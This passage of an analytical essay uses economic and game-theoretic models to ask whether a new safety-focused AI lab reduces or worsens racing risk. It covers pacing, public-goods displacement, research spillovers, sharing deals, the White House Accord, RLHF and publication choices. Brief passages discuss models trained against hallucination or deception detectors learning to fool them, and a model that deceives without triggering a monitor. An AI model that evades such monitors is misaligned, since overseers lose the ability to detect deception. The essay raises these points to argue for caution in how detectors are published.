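A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. A longer lag therefore makes secret racing more tempting.

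Permanent pacing is still impossible when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. With a constant hazard above the upper cutoff, it is possible however long the lag is. Between the two cutoffs, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. With g at 0.5, the formulas give a maximum lag of about 22 months at a hazard of 0.15, but only about eight months at a hazard of 0.12. Raising g to 0.6 extends the maximum at a hazard of 0.15 to about four years.

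When the lag is too long, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios suggested. Both would be better off if both paced, but each would gain by secretly racing. With no lag, the middle region is more hopeful, because a firm that trusts its rival to pace has no reason to race.

This is the best argument in the model for the first step of Amodei's plan. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag, or even remove it. This works only if rivals soon learn what the evaluators see. Evaluators who told only the lab's own board about its progress might make the lab safer, but they wouldn't reassure its competitors. Transparency also isn't sufficient, because in the version with a lag, racing from a level start is always an equilibrium, however short the lag is.

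### What two firms cannot tell us about a third

Fudenberg and Koh assume two firms and no new entrants, so their model can't show whether a new lab makes pacing more or less likely. It also leaves out any danger from the new lab's own systems. Risk depends only on how far the frontier is from the threshold, so a third lab just behind the leader would add none, which is very different from the any-lab assumption.

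For the same reason, a lab that is behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down. In both profiles, the firm that is behind goes at full speed. Only the leader can slow the frontier, so a cautious lab has a reason to want to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

A rough extension of the constant-hazard formulas suggests that a third firm could have mixed effects. If it reduces each of the others' profits just as the second firm does, advancing together is worth less. The firms would then have more to gain from pacing together, and the payoff cutoff for doing so would fall from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)(α − 2β). But a leader whose two rivals both race would still slow down alone only if the hazard exceeded (1 − g)α, so permanent racing would be just as hard to rule out. Each firm would also have two rivals to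 watch. This calculation doesn't include the racing pressure that other models predict when a competitor joins.

Pacing may encourage new labs to enter. If the leaders hold back, a newcomer that races can catch up sooner, and the leaders then have to persuade it to pace too. A government could prevent this by keeping new labs out, but some critics of the 2026 proposals already worried that intervention would mainly protect the incumbents and their profits.

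## Is the published research extra, and do rivals use it?

Faster safety progress can make labs more willing to wait, but a new lab speeds it up only if its papers add to what its rivals would have known and used anyway. The papers may add much less than they seem to, because rivals can cut their own safety research when another lab does it for them, and the researchers might have written the same papers elsewhere.

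### Why rivals may do less of their own

Published safety research is nearly a public good, and economists have a standard theory of who pays for public goods. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who each divide their income between private spending and a contribution to the public good, taking everyone else's contributions as given. In the model, each person wants to give less when others give more.

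Suppose an incumbent lab has 90 units of money a year. It spends x on its products and the rest on safety research, and it benefits from the total amount of safety research, G, no matter who does it. Its payoff is

ln x + ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. (The numbers and logarithms are made up, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* also adds a private and a public term in this way.) One more unit is worth 1/x if it goes to products and 1/G if it goes to research, so the lab does best when x = G. On its own, it spends 45 on each.

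Now a cautious lab joins, with 90 units of its own, and cares twice as much about safety research. Its payoff is ln x + 2 ln G, so it does best when G = 2x. If the incumbent does g₁ units of research and the cautious lab g₂, both are content when

90 − g₁ = g₁ + g₂

2(90 − g₂) = g₁ + g₂

In the solution, the cautious lab publishes g₂ = 54 units of research, but the total rises only from 45 to 72 because the incumbent cuts its own research by 27, to g₁ = 18. The incumbent then has 27 more units for its products, and in a race it might spend them on speed.

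Displacement is partial here because the cautious lab brought new money. It would be full if the money came from the incumbent. Suppose investors move 30 units from the incumbent to a new organisation that spends all of it on safety research. The incumbent has 60 left, sees that the new organisation is doing 30 units of research, and does only 15 itself, so the total is still 45. MIT OpenCourseWare derives the same result for a government that taxes a contributor to pay for the public good. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists it among the findings that startled economists at the time.

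Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version for transfers between contributors and explain when it fails. It can fail when a contributor stops contributing. If the investors had moved 60 units instead of 30, the incumbent would have cut its research to zero and could have cut no further, so the total would have risen to 60.

Displacement is also full if the incumbent wants a fixed total amount of safety research and does only what others leave undone. There is no displacement if the incumbent wasn't doing any safety research. So a new lab's research adds the most when its rivals were doing the least safety research themselves, provided that they use the new lab's work.

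Splitting the money between two labs can even reduce the total amount of research. If the incumbent would otherwise have had all 180 units of money, it would have done 90 units of research, more than the 72 that the two labs do together.

Full displacement seems unlikely for real labs. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) gives two reasons why displacement can be incomplete: contributors may value the act of giving, or may benefit more from their own contribution than from other people's. A lab's own safety team helps it recruit and works on its own models, so a rival's papers are an imperfect substitute. But richer models don't always predict less displacement. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, a gift can reduce other contributions by more than its own size.

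Some research is also too expensive for any single lab to want to fund. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies do too little safety research partly because it has large upfront costs and partly because others share the benefits. If a cautious lab pays for a big experiment that nobody else would have run, that research is extra. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would rather have one specialised insurer cover the major developers. That insurer would have to pay for a disaster at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund research they could all use.

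### Who would have done the research anyway?

**Additional research** is safety research that nobody would have done if the cautious lab had not existed. Say the lab publishes 100 units. Its staff would have produced 50 of them at other labs, universities or nonprofits, and other people would soon have made another 10 of the same discoveries. That leaves 40. If rivals cut their own research by half of any increase, as in the two-lab example, the world ends up with 20 more units than it would have had. (The other 60 don't cause any extra displacement, because rivals would have responded to them in either case.)

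Nobody knows what share of the published research is extra. A new safety-minded lab will hire many people who already work on safety. But a company can raise money from investors who would never give it to a nonprofit, and spend it on computing power and training newcomers. Some of its researchers might otherwise have done the same work at a lab that didn't let them publish it.

A method that arrives six months early could also be very valuable, even if somebody else would have found it anyway, because in the calibrated race three labs get through the entire takeoff period in 18 months.

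#### Does safety research need its own frontier lab?

Anthropic's original argument that good safety research requires the most capable models is the best reason to think much of the research is extra. Researchers need to retrain these models and look inside them, which ordinary customers can't do. If the leading labs won't let outsiders do this, researchers have to build a frontier model themselves.

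The usual reply is that outside researchers' access depends on policy. A leading lab could invite them in, or a government could require it to. Much interpretability work can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, although these are usually weaker than the best private models.

This reply is more persuasive now that Amodei himself has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. If labs can do this for evaluators, they could presumably do it for alignment researchers too.

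Developing a new training method at another lab is a bigger request than evaluating a model there. Evaluators mostly test existing models, while developing a method may require training many versions of a large model with a great deal of the host's computing power. The host can also end the arrangement or object to publication. So the frontier-access argument is fairly good for research on how to train the strongest models, and weaker for research that can be done on smaller ones. A lab that relies on this argument also has to stay near the frontier, where, judging by several of the competition models discussed earlier, a newcomer puts the most pressure on its rivals.

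### Can rivals use what they read?

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, gave economists a standard model of research that leaks between competitors. Two firms choose how much research to do, x₁ and x₂, and then compete to sell the same product. The first firm's cost of making each unit is

c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂

and the second firm's is the same with the labels swapped. Here β is the spillover parameter (unrelated to the β in the race models). It is 0 if a firm keeps its research secret, and 1 if the research lowers the rival's cost as much as its own. To apply this to AI, we can think of c as including the cost of making a system safe enough to sell.

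The table uses made-up values. A is 60, the price is 123 minus the total quantity sold, and x units of research cost x².

| Spillover β | Research by each firm | Fall in each firm's cost | Research if they plan it jointly | Fall in cost if they plan it jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 25.2 | 50.4 |

When everything leaks, each firm does half as much research as when nothing does, because its research would help its competitor as much as itself. Costs still fall by the same amount in both cases, since the reduction depends on β only through (2 − β)(1 + β), which equals 2 when β is 0 or 1. If the firms plan their research together, they count the benefit to both, and full sharing then reduces costs almost three times as much.

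A cautious lab may want to help its rivals be safe, so it might publish everything while they publish nothing. If the cautious lab keeps doing 18 units of research, the rival in this example raises its own research from 18 units to about 32 instead of free-riding. The published research lowers the rival's costs and lets it sell more, so each further reduction is worth more to it, and extra research in this model never becomes less useful. But the cautious lab's sales fall from 27 units to about 16. A lab that depends on its sales to stay at the frontier can't ignore this, although safety methods probably affect a rival's total costs much less than they do in this example.

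In this model, a rival benefits from leaked research without doing anything. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a firm has to do research of its own to understand and use other people's. They called this ability **absorptive capacity**. A simplified version of their formula is

useful knowledge = M + γE

where M is the firm's own research, E is the research that others have made available, and γ is the share of it that the firm can absorb. This share rises with M.

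Suppose other organisations have published 80 units of safety research. A lab that does 20 units itself and can absorb 60% of the published work has 68 units of useful knowledge. If it cuts its own research to 5 units and can then absorb only 20%, it has 21. Doing 15 fewer units of research has reduced its useful knowledge by 47 units. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that spillovers can encourage firms to do more research when outside knowledge is hard to learn, and they found some support for this in data on American manufacturers.

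A rival has a reason to keep a safety team even when it can read another lab's papers for free. The size of the team it needs depends on the method. A written recipe such as Constitutional AI probably requires less expertise than an interpretability tool that somebody has to adapt to a particular model.

A new lab can also reduce its rivals' absorptive capacity by hiring their safety researchers. The rivals then have more published research available but fewer people who can use it. The founders of a cautious lab reduce their former employer's capacity as soon as they leave.

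### What if only careful labs want it?

A rival that could use a safety method may decide not to. In 2026, critics of relying on technical research argued that safety research without regulation could make things worse. Cautious labs adopt the new safeguards and slow down, they said, while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. The reckless labs then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research. Eventually the leading lab is more reckless than it would have been without the safety research.

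Jensen and colleagues' contest rule gives a rough test. Under this rule, a lab's chance of winning is its share of total speed. Suppose two labs each have a speed of 10, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If the cautious lab has a 90% chance of being safe and the reckless lab has a 70% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Now suppose a new method would raise the cautious lab's chance of being safe to 95% but slow it down, and the reckless lab won't use it.

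If the cautious lab's speed falls to 8, it wins about 44% of the time and the total risk is 18.9%, slightly lower than before. At a speed of 6, the risk is 20.6%. The method raises the total risk only if it slows the cautious lab by more than a third, which would be a large slowdown for a safety method to cause.

The argument is much stronger if small leads are decisive. If the faster lab always wins, any slowdown by the cautious lab means the reckless lab wins, and the risk rises from 20% to 30%. Compounding has a similar effect, since a lab that starts slightly behind may fall much further behind. But under any-lab risk, the method lowers the total risk from 37% to 33.5% even if the cautious lab always loses, as long as the reckless lab does not become less safe.

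The argument's weakest step is probably the claim that cautious labs will be much slower. Even the argument's supporters accept that the leading labs have had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. But the designation came from a dispute about a government contract, so it is poor evidence that using published safety methods makes a lab slower.

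If the cautious lab invented the method and would have used it anyway, its slowdown results from its caution rather than from publication. Publishing the method adds to the problem only if other fairly careful labs adopt it and fall behind too.

The argument gives a reason to work on methods that barely slow labs down. If the method in the example slowed nobody down and raised the reckless lab's chance of being safe from 70% to 85%, the risk would be 10%. The argument also supports the critics' recommendation to spend more on policy. Regulators can make a safeguard compulsory only once somebody has developed it, so research and regulation each make the other more useful.

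### Sharing in return for restraint

So far, the cautious lab has given its research away, but it could instead ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader shares technology with a rival that agrees to stop competing.

In the model, two states compete, and one starts with more knowledge of AI. In each period, a state that does research pays for it and may make a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery that takes a state beyond what either knew before could be transformative AI, which ends the race and leaves the loser worse off from then on.

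Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it passes one older discovery to the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts doing research, the deal ends permanently.

Both states can gain from the deal. The leader is sure to win, the laggard gets new technology without having to discover it, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is trying things for the first time. But the deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the states can agree if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more ahead, racing is too little threat to the leader for it to agree.

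Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can be less reliable than sharing technology with it. The leader's advantage grows while it pays, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the payments stop. A laggard that expects this may race while it still can, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race if the leader cheats. In some cases, though, cash works and sharing doesn't.

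Stafford and Trager found that some deals can hold even when one side can't see what the other is doing. If transformative AI is probably a long way off, or accidents are likely or severe, a laggard may gain too little from secret research to risk losing the technology it receives under the deal.

Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states with nuclear weapons promised to share civilian nuclear technology with states that gave up pursuing weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. The treaty is probably one reason, but some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

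#### Could a cautious lab make this kind of deal?

To get promises from rivals in return for its safety research, a cautious lab would have to be ahead of them and withhold some of that research, because they won't promise anything for a paper they can already download.

A cautious lab would also find it hard to carry out a threat to withhold safety research. If a rival's system can cause a catastrophe, keeping safety methods from that rival endangers the cautious lab too. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader's threat is believable because the technology it would withhold makes its rival more competitive. A cautious lab might therefore do better to publish its safety methods freely and bargain with something commercially valuable, such as access to its best models.

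The deal could also be reversed and made before the new lab exists. An incumbent could offer the founders access to its frontier models if they agree not to build their own. The founders would get the access their research needs, and the incumbent would avoid a competitor. If the same logic applies, the incumbent would agree only when the founders were likely to succeed without the deal.

Labs can attach conditions to sharing without asking anyone to leave the race. Faias and colleagues describe Varian's result that two contributors to a public good can both gain if each subsidises the other's contribution. Two labs like the incumbent in the first example, each with 90 units of money, each do 30 units of safety research if left alone. If each promises to match the other's research unit for unit, each does 45, and both are better off. The promise discourages free-riding because a lab that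 cuts its own research also loses its rival's matching research.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a much looser, voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

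According to Mascellino, the companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They also agreed on four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

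Regular meetings could help with several of the problems above. A lab can't always tell from a paper how to make a method work on its own models, and talking to the people who developed it may be the quickest way to learn. The promised controls could also increase demand for published research, since companies that have to monitor their models need methods for doing so. And if all six companies adopt the same safeguards, none falls behind by being the only careful one.

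But the accord lacks the conditions that sustain Stafford and Trager's deal. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start". Nobody agreed to leave the race or slow down, and a company that attends the meetings but ignores the advice keeps its access to whatever its rivals publish. The large gains in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model came from firms planning research together, which is different from agreeing on standards.

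The agreement may become stricter. It allows for later laws or regulations, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. If Congress made the controls compulsory, reckless American labs would have to adopt them too, but foreign competitors might be free to ignore them.

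## What if published safety work also speeds up capabilities?

The safety methods discussed so far don't directly make AI stronger, although labs could respond to them by building stronger systems. Many real methods improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a model that follows instructions well is less likely to do something its developer never intended, and customers will also pay more for it.

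*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes improving models' behaviour by adding synthetic text to their training data, argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to add and barely reduces capability. A technique that increases capability should be even more attractive, so it should spread easily. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model trained to rely on concepts that people can understand. It is competitive with open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. If the same approach works at the frontier, rivals will have a commercial reason to adopt it, and it may also speed up their progress.

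Jensen and colleagues' equations show how the two effects combine. In their model, A is the productivity of spending on safety, B is the productivity of spending on speed, and θ is the size of the safety tax. Suppose every lab adopts a method that multiplies A by a and B by b. If their spending stays the same, each lab's odds of being safe are multiplied by

a / b^θ

Every lab's speed rises by the same proportion, so no lab's chance of winning changes. The method therefore has the same effect in this model as a pure safety method that multiplies A by a / b^θ.

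Suppose a lab has a 90% chance of being safe, and a method makes safety spending 50% more productive. If θ is 1 and the method also makes speed spending 20% more productive, the lab's chance of being safe rises to about 92%. If the method instead doubles the productivity of speed spending, that chance falls to 87%. But if θ is only 0.25, the chance rises to about 92% even with that doubling. The model doesn't represent when systems arrive, so it leaves out the harm from strong systems arriving before other safety research is ready.

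### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train a second model to give answers that the first scores highly. This lets developers train for qualities they can recognise but can't define precisely.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards harder alignment research. He later defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he recalls that Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people from the start. When he published the essay, OpenAI had already released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

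One critic replied to Christiano that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

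The evidence on this was poor. OpenAI had trained one model on answers that people rated highly and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the later model was modestly better. But the models may have differed in other ways. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Another commenter blamed its behavior on poor training.

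Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of this money would go directly towards AGI. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had brought more competitors into the race.

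#### Was it needed, or would it have come anyway?

Christiano's main defences of the early work were that researchers have to get basic methods working before they can study how those methods fail, and that several more ambitious alignment proposals use the same technical parts. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important.

These defences are in tension. As another commenter pointed out, if somebody else would have done the work anyway, doing it caused little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently still matters.

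Christiano could be right about this because the safety and commercial benefits can arrive at different times. If early research brings a method forward by a year, but the method has no commercial value for the first ten months, safety researchers get a year's head start and companies get only two months. But Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research didn't work well on models like GPT-3. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. If researchers could do little with their head start, they would have lost less by waiting.

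RLHF probably sped up commercial AI somewhat, but this debate doesn't establish that the harm was larger than the benefit. Much of the alleged harm came from the popularity of ChatGPT, whose release could have started a race even if OpenAI had kept the method secret.

### Can a partial success cause an early deployment?

Safety research could also do harm by making a dangerous system good enough to release. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that alignment difficulties may hold back capability development, since labs can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems. If so, researchers who solve some of these difficulties also help labs advance capabilities.

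Suppose a lab has built an AI agent to run other companies' computer systems. In its first year, the agent has a 30% chance of an obvious failure, such as deleting a customer's records, and a 5% chance of a catastrophic failure that no existing test can detect. The lab won't release the agent unless the chance of an obvious failure is below 10%. A new alignment method reduces that chance to 3% but has no effect on the hidden failure. So the lab releases the agent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 5%.

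This argument works only if the lab would have held the system back without the method, and if the remaining danger is too high for everyone else. A lab might release such a system because some of the system's failures are hidden. But even a lab that fully understands the danger might release it if other people would bear most of the loss.

For example, say a lab would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and lose $100 billion in a disaster. It will accept a risk of up to 10%. If the whole world would gain $50 billion and lose $10 trillion, the highest risk worth taking for the world is 0.5%. A method that cuts the risk from 15% to 5% then leads to a release that is bad for the world, while one that cuts it to 0.4% leads to a release that is good for the world. The range between 0.5% and 10% is the "dangerous valley" from earlier, and it is wider when the lab bears less of the loss.

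Competition weakens the argument. If five labs have similar systems, all five must hold back to avoid the danger, and the most reckless one probably won't. The release would then happen anyway, and the method would make it safer. The argument also assumes that the obvious failures and the hidden ones have different causes. If they share a cause, a method that fixes it will also reduce the hidden danger.

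So a partial fix is most worrying when every lab is waiting and the fix removes the failures that let them see the danger. This is another reason to be frank about what a method can't do.

### What if every lab published everything?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all the labs would slow down. This challenges the intuition that labs should at least keep pure capability research to themselves.

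In this version of the model, N labs work from one shared frontier. Progress depends on z, the average share of computing power they spend on capability research. They all finish the takeoff period after T(z) months, with a total hazard of H(z). No lab can get ahead, so each wins the commercial prize with probability 1/N whatever it does.

Let W be what a lab can expect to be worth if there is no catastrophe. Its payoff is

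W · e^(−H(z) − rT(z))

where r is the monthly discount rate. The lab wants a low hazard and an early arrival.

Now suppose one lab increases its research share by a small amount, δ. The average rises by only δ/N. If H′(z) is the hazard added by each unit of average research, and τ(z) is the number of months that unit saves, then the lab

- adds H′(z) · δ/N to the hazard it faces
- saves τ(z) · δ/N months, each worth r.

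It stops when the cost equals the gain. δ/N appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves H′(z) = rτ(z). Dividing by τ(z) gives

V = r

because V, the value of a month, is the hazard added for each month saved. This is also the condition for labs that choose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff.

When labs have separate frontiers, N doesn't cancel, and the earlier racing condition applies. The next table uses the three-lab calibration to separate that condition's two incentives to hurry, which are the hazard that a lab leaves out of its own calculations and the chance to win the prize. The 37-month figure comes from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

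| Arrangement | V at which labs stop speeding up (a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate frontiers, ordinary race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate frontiers, each lab counts all of its own hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate frontiers, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
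| One shared frontier | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

#### Why real publication would achieve less

The result holds only if every lab publishes everything immediately. If labs delay publication, each has a head start for the length of the delay. In the calibrated contest, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6, so part of the incentive to race returns.

Labs would also be tempted to keep their best research private. If one of three evenly matched labs secretly got a year ahead, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 55%. The model doesn't include anything that would stop this secrecy.

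The model leaves out foreign rivals, which are a further problem. A foreign lab could read everything the others publish, publish nothing itself and pull ahead, which would give the others a reason to race again. Sharing findings only among domestic labs would avoid this, but somebody would have to stop the findings from leaking.

One cautious lab can't produce this result alone. If it published its capability findings while its rivals kept theirs private, it would give up any lead it had, and the rivals could still race each other.

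In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects open code and science to narrow the gap between competitors and let more groups reach the frontier. If the leader then needed six more months to finish its safety work, it might have to give up its lead to a less careful team. It would also find it harder to use a safety method that made its system slower.

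The two analyses differ mainly on whether a competitor can still get ahead. In the shared-frontier model none can, so there is nothing to gain by going faster. In Bostrom's analysis, competitors share most of what they know, but one can still finish first. His assumption seems closer to what would happen if labs published a lot but not everything, which is much easier to imagine than complete openness. Partial openness about capabilities could therefore make a race worse even if complete openness would end it.

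### Which results should a cautious lab publish?

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. To follow this advice, a lab has to know which of its results are mainly about safety.

Researchers' intuitions about this can be wrong. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models did better on safety.

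| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |

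For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%. So a paper that reports only a better MT-Bench score may be showing a gain in capabilities. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a method that reduces it is more likely to improve safety in a way that ordinary progress would not.

These were 2024 models, and a correlation across models can't show what a particular method does. A lab should test how each method affects capabilities as well as safety before publishing it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that some alignment techniques could help malicious people control AI systems, and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk.

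Some results are easy to decide about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that certain safety advances offer little competitive advantage, and compares sharing them to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. Evidence that a common training method makes models deceptive probably belongs in this group, as do most ways of monitoring models for dangerous behaviour. A cautious lab should publish these quickly, and keep most of its pure capability research private unless its rivals agree to share theirs.

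It is harder to decide whether to publish methods like RLHF, which can improve both safety and capabilities. If a lab keeps such a method secret but uses it in a successful product, rivals may hurry to catch up without getting any of the safety benefit. Secrecy makes more sense if the lab also keeps the method out of its products, or if the method would greatly speed up capabilities and rivals are unlikely to find it soon.

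#### The case for and against publishing interpretability research

Engineers can use what interpretability researchers learn about models to build better ones. Anthropic, for instance, published research on induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier example of a pattern and continue it in the same way. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes how this research helped inspire two new model designs, H3 and Hyena. It concludes that these designs probably won't bring advanced AI much closer, but that the danger of publishing such research is real.

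*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives other examples of interpretability improving models, including better image-recognition systems. In August 2025, Potts thought interpretability's contribution to safety had so far been disappointing. If that continued, publishing interpretability research would be harder to justify on safety grounds.

Some companies now want to use interpretability during training. Goodfire's *Our Series B* reports that the company used it to halve a language model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire trained a detector to recognise hallucinations and rewarded the model when the detector found fewer of them. But a model trained this way may learn to fool the detector instead of hallucinating less. Goodfire's researchers agreed that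 such techniques were immature and probably shouldn't yet be used on frontier models.

If a lab publishes its best deception detector, a rival might train a model against it and end up with one that deceives people without setting it off. That is a reason for caution about publication even if the work doesn't speed up capabilities. A lab can publish the general method and keep some detectors private for testing.

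Publishing most interpretability research still seems better than withholding it. Outside researchers can find mistakes in it and build on it, and rivals need it to check their own models. Its known effects on capabilities have been fairly small, but this is limited reassurance. Better tools will be more useful for both safety and capabilities, and one important discovery could matter more than all the harmless papers before it.

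When a finding suggests a much more efficient way to build models, a lab could first show it to a few safety researchers at other labs who agree not to use it for capabilities. This would delay the benefits, and a rival might break the agreement, but the lab could still publish later, whereas it couldn't take back a published paper. Secrecy would also give the lab a commercial advantage, so people who don't profit from it should help decide what the lab withholds.

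## When do the spillovers outweigh the racing pressure?

Nobody seems to have published a game in which a new lab joins a race and its safety research also helps the other labs. Jensen and colleagues suggested both features for future work, proposing to let labs enter and leave and to study when it is safer for labs to share insights that make them more productive. Fudenberg and Koh model two fixed firms, neither of which can change the rate of safety progress. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a cautious entrant, but in their argument it helps by changing how private firms race rather than by giving them research.

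In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a company that provides a language model decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains over fees with several firms that want to use the model. Those firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. The provider's safety work can benefit all of them, much as a published method would, but they pay for it and there is no race.

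*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives a break-even condition for a different problem, in which all the labs are already in the race. An intermediary arranges for labs to share computing power and data, which speeds up progress, and charges a fee that exactly covers the added risk of catastrophe.

An older approach ignores strategy. Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, estimated how much knowledge about building AGI a safety project can produce, per unit of safety knowledge, and still do more good than harm. Under a simple rule in this spirit, things go well if the world does enough safety research relative to its capability research. Suppose the world does 3 units of safety research for every 97 of capability research, and a new lab adds 2 units of safety research and 8 of capability research. The ratio rises from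 about 3% to about 5%, so the lab looks helpful even though it mostly does capability research.

That rule is too favorable to new labs because it leaves out how rivals respond. It also depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of research, even though labs could finish a dangerous system before anybody finishes the safety work.

### A small model with both effects

The model below is a new illustration, not a published result. It uses Jensen and colleagues' contest rule but is simple enough to solve by hand.

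There are n labs. Each chooses a speed p between 0 and 1, and its chance of winning is its share of the total speed. If it wins, its system is safe with probability

A(1 − dp)

Here A is the chance that the system would be safe if the lab took as long as it liked, and d is how much haste adds to the danger. (In earlier sections, d was a lab's loss from a disaster.) With A at 0.9 and d at 0.5, a lab working at a speed of 0.4 has a 72% chance of building a safe system.

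A lab gets 1 if it wins with a safe system and nothing otherwise. If P is the total speed of its rivals, its expected payoff is

u = p/(p + P) × A(1 − dp)

Going slightly faster raises the first factor and lowers the second. The lab does best when the proportional gain from a bit more speed equals the proportional loss:

P / (p(p + P)) = d / (1 − dp)

If the labs are identical, P is (n − 1)p, and the left side becomes (n − 1)/(np). Solving for p gives

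p = (n − 1) / ((2n − 1)d)

and putting this back into the formula for safety gives

chance of a safe outcome = A × n / (2n − 1)

This assumes winner-only risk, and it holds until p reaches 1, the performance limit.

| Labs | Speed if d = 1 | Chance of a safe outcome | Rise in A that would offset one more lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667A | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.600A | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.571A | 2.9% |
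| 5 | 0.444 | 0.556A | 1.9% |

The last column is the **break-even spillover**, the smallest shared safety improvement that leaves total risk no higher than before the lab entered. For a lab that joins n others, it is

1 / ((2n − 1)(n + 1))

For example, suppose A is 0.75. Two labs then have a 50% chance of a safe outcome, and adding a third lab lowers it to 45%. If the third lab publishes safety research that raises A to 0.833 for everyone, the chance goes back to 50%.

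The requirement falls quickly as the number of labs grows, because the incumbents have already given up most of the safety they would lose to competition. The chance of a safe outcome stays above A/2 regardless of the number of labs.

A can't exceed 1, though, so if it starts above 0.9, the third lab can't raise it enough to offset the extra haste its entry causes. Even a method that removed all of the danger unrelated to haste would leave that extra haste in place. Safety research of this kind is therefore most likely to offset the harm from a lab's entry when AI would be quite dangerous even without a race.

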